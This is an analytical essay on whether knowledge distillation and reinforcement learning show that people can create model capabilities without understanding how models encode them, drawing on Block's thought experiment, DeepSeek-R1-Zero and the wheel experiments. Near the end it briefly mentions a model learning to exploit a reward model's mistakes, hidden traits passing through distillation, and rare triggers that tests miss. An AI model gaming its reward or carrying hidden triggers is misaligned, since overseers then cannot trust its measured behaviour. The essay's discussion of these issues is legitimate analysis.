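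Block also considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He assumed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are then 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible.

A real student network has to fit in a computer, so it can't store a table of the teacher's outputs for every possible input. The smaller network in Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiment had about 1.3 million weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images.

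A smaller table could store the training images and give each new image the output stored for the most similar one. The missing-3 experiment is evidence against the student working this way, because a table built from a transfer set without 3s would hardly ever output "3", but the student recognized most 3s.

Distillation can, however, copy a table of memorized answers. Some of Behrens and Zdeborová's students could answer sums missing from their own transfer set only because their teacher had memorized those sums. Testing the students on those sums alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that they could add. A test can show that a student has learned a general method only if the inputs are new to both the student and the teacher.

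Premise 1 also requires more than an imitation of style. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The early imitations of ChatGPT deceived raters in a similar way.

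DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student passed a more demanding test, the AIME 2024 math contest, where a confident style can't produce correct answers. The problems were public before DeepSeek released the student, so leaked answers may have raised its score. But the same base model scored much lower when trained with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher, and leaked answers in its pretraining data can't easily explain that difference.

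Premise 1 still holds only for abilities someone has tested. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* deliberately uses "capability" for measures of a model's outputs, such as perplexity and next-token agreement. Han's student model scored well on agreement but wrote poor long passages.

### What distillation adds to copying a file

Premise 2, that no step uses an understanding of the encoding, is true of ordinary distillation but proves little by itself. Anyone can copy a model's weights without understanding them, and the copy will have all the original's capabilities. Someone can photocopy a book in a language they can't read, but that doesn't show that a person could write the book without knowing the language.

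Distillation is more informative because it doesn't have to transfer the teacher's encoding to the student. DeepSeek's teacher has 671 billion weights, too many to fit into a student with 32 billion. Suh and Jha's students consisted of logic gates, which have no place for their teachers' weights.

| | Copying a weight file | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier needs | The weights | The teacher's outputs for a transfer set |
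| Design of the copy | Same as the original's | Any design that can learn the task |
| Encoding in the copy | Identical | Forms during the student's own training |
| Abilities the outputs don't show | Kept | Mostly lost in experiments with small students that started from random weights |
| Behavior on inputs nobody has tried | Same as the original's | May differ |

A training program can therefore find a working encoding using only examples of the right behavior. Ordinary training does the same with labels instead of a teacher's outputs. Distillation involves creation in this limited sense, because the student's encoding may be new, but the function the student computes comes from the teacher.

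A distilled student also differs from a system that relays another's answers, because it keeps working after its developer has lost all access to the teacher. Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions and answers them. If Anthropic's account is correct, Moonshot ran a relay of this kind when it forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

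Block judges the stored-answers machine differently from a machine whose designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. He says the intelligence the second machine shows is its own. A student that applies a method to new problems is more like the second machine, even if it learned the method from its teacher's outputs.

### A copy needs an original

Premise 3 moves from copying to creating, and the obvious objection is that a copy needs an original. A student's developer doesn't have to work out how to produce a capability, because the teacher's developer has already found a way. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* itself describes its results as "replication, not creation".

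The objection defeats premise 3, but claim (b) could still be true if people made the original model without understanding its encoding. For example, Hinton and colleagues' large digit network began with random weights and learned from human-labeled images without a teacher model, and nobody understood the encoding it formed.

The people who labeled the images could recognize a 3, but few could have explained how their eyes and brains did it. Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that people can have a skill without being able to state its rules. Labeling digits takes only know-how, so people could provide the network's examples without being able to describe how they encoded the ability themselves.

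Base models learn from people in much the same way. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Learning to predict the next token uses the same loss whether the text was written by people or by a teacher model. The people didn't have to know how their brains encode grammar for the model to learn grammar from their writing.

This reply is less convincing for mathematics. The writers of algebra textbooks understand algebra and explain its methods in words a model can learn from. Someone who doubts claim (b) can therefore say the original capability still came from human understanding. One way to answer this doubt is to look for a model that learned a method nobody had shown it.

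### Learning to reason from checked answers

DeepSeek attempted something close to this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions in this stage. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. A program rewarded attempts that reached the correct answer and followed a set format, with the reasoning before the answer.

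The training method compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, ignoring the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

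Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's and nearly as high as DeepSeek-R1's. It scored 75.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. It also began to write longer traces, check its work and try other approaches, although the program did not directly reward any of these behaviors. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, concludes that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is enough to produce strong reasoning.

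But the model had already learned a lot from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the training text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model must have seen many reasoning traces. This let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add model-written text, but that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned indirectly from those models.

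DeepSeek's account has also met with suspicion. In September 2025, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by those models, but it did not publish its training data with the paper. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method didn't need such examples. US agencies made a similar accusation a year later.

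R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that selecting successful attempts can greatly improve a model's reasoning without demonstrations at that stage, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without any examples of reasoning in its training.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition is a cleaner but much smaller example. It had no teacher model or human writing to learn from. It directly supports claim (b), because the researchers created the capability before they worked out how the network encoded it.

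### Where the originals end

A doubter can ask where the copied capabilities first came from. DeepSeek's student models learned from DeepSeek-R1, which came from a base model that had learned from human writing. The writers learned from other people, using brains that evolved through natural selection. Nobody at any stage needed a description of how the weights or brains encoded the capabilities.

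Ryle argued that explicit understanding can't always come before skill. If doing something skillfully always required consulting a rule, applying that rule skillfully would require another rule, and so on forever. Some skill must therefore exist without a stated rule. Daniel Dennett called such abilities "competence without comprehension", and natural selection can produce them without anyone understanding how they work.

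The human understanding involved in this history is of subjects such as algebra, not of how brains or networks encode them. Reinforcement learning also depends on people who know enough mathematics to supply problems and their correct answers. Selection by results can therefore produce an encoding that no one has explained, but people may still need to understand the task to decide which results to select.

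### An experiment with a wheel

People might also improve their own technology by selecting changes for their results, without understanding why they work. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this idea in a 2019 experiment described in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-meter sloping track. They could place a weight at one of 12 positions on each of the wheel's four spokes, giving 20,736 possible settings.

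The wheel's speed depended on two things. Weights close to the axle made it easier to spin, and weights toward the top and front could give it a better start. These aims partly conflict, because moving a weight outward for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

In the main version, 70 French university students formed 14 chains of five. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in the chain. After their tries, participants saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

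| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try, in meters per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 meters per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between their starting speed and the maximum. Participants' predictions did not improve. They could choose "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", so guessing would have given about 3.3 correct answers.

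In a second version, participants also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speeds rose at about the same rate as in the first version. Most theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. People who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of wheels, and did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other. DeepSeek left human-written solutions out of R1-Zero's training partly because it similarly suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

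François Osiurak and colleagues later challenged the finding about understanding. They noticed that "no difference", one of the options in the original test, was never the correct answer. When they repeated the experiment with new tests that left it out, understanding rose along with speed. The extra option is a flaw, because it adds wrong guesses and makes a small improvement harder to detect. But it would lower scores at every position in the chain, so it doesn't obviously explain why the first experiment found no improvement.

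*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The researchers scored each written theory from 0 to 4. The average score rose by about 0.4 points per person along the first four positions in a chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were related to neither theory scores nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants practiced building wheels but then had to compare finished ones.

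All the Gothenburg participants except the first in each chain inherited written theories. This may explain part of the difference, because understanding also rose slightly along the chains in Derex and colleagues' second version.

In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd had already denied that they considered reasoning irrelevant. They claimed only that technology can improve without a matching rise in individuals' understanding. In an earlier computer-based experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), they found that people's reasoning mattered for inventing things, but that groups could make more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

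The three wheel experiments gave conflicting results on whether understanding grows as a technology improves. Even if it usually does, that wouldn't show that the improvement required understanding, because people can learn why something works by getting it to work. But the experiments don't show improvement without any understanding either, because participants in the original one favored sensible settings from the beginning. Similarly, R1-Zero's base model could already produce some good solutions, so in both cases there were promising attempts to select from.

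The wheel is also a much easier problem than training a network. If someone tried 25 random settings, the best would on average beat about 96% of all possible settings. Random guessing would almost never find a good setting for the billions of weights in a language model. Training succeeds because a program calculates which way to move each weight, and people understand that calculation.

### Encoding, training process and task

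The argument from distillation is persuasive partly because "understanding" can mean several things. People may understand how a model encodes its abilities, the process that trains it, or the task it performs, and they need each kind of understanding to a different degree.

| What people might understand | Distillation | Reinforcement learning, as in R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoding:** how weights and internal activity hold the ability | Not needed | Not needed |
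| **Training process:** how data, loss and updates change a model | Needed | Needed |
| **Task:** what counts as doing it well | Less needed, because the teacher supplies answers | Needed to choose problems and check answers |

Hinton and colleagues used their understanding of the training process to work out how temperature affects the strength of the teacher's signal. Some knowledge about training comes from trial and error. DeepSeek compared its training method with an older one, PPO, which did considerably worse when one setting had its usual value of 0.95. When engineers raised it to 1.0, PPO nearly caught up. They could find the better value by testing, but they had to know that the setting existed and might matter.

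Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results people can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. It also found no dependable automatic reward for tasks such as writing. When a second model supplies the rewards, long training can teach the first to exploit the second's mistakes instead of doing the task better. More computation doesn't fix this, because selection then favors the wrong results.

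Distillation lets a developer rely on the teacher's knowledge of the task. A developer who reads no Korean could collect Korean text, run it through a teacher and train a student that writes Korean. They could measure how often the two models agreed, but they couldn't tell whether either wrote well. DeepSeek's developers relied less on their teacher, because they checked its solutions against known answers.

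People can learn a task's methods from a reasoning trace without understanding how the model encodes those methods. Distillation removes the need to understand the encoding and reduces the need to understand the task, but it still requires some understanding of the training process.

Claim (b) is true of encodings, but mainly because of how people make teacher models. It doesn't imply claim (c), that understanding an encoding gives people no power to create capabilities. People baked bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, but learning about yeast helped them bake. Similarly, Wadhwa and colleagues could have distilled their teacher model without knowing which attention heads tracked objects, but knowing this helped them train a better student.

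### What understanding is still needed for

A developer who distills a model knows which outputs went into the transfer set but may not know everything the student learned from them. Filtering out every mention of owls did not stop students from acquiring a preference for owls. Tests can reveal such traits only if someone thinks to look for them.

Tests also support only limited conclusions. If a student passes all of n randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of input. The tests could also easily miss a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, but someone can confirm that a small compiled model has no such trigger by reading its program.

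Predicting how a model will behave on untested inputs is difficult for the same reason. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and format but not for its choice of language, and its traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its AIME score gave no indication of this. DeepSeek reduced the mixing in DeepSeek-R1 by rewarding traces for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It could do this without understanding the encoding, but only after observing the problem.

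Developers can also remove an ability without understanding how a model encodes it, as Lee and colleagues did. But they need examples of what to remove and a great deal of computation, and they must then test whether the ability comes back. Understanding the encoding can let them predict the effect of a removal. In the example of adding on a clock, they can use the formulas to calculate how much removing one step size will reduce the correct answer's lead.
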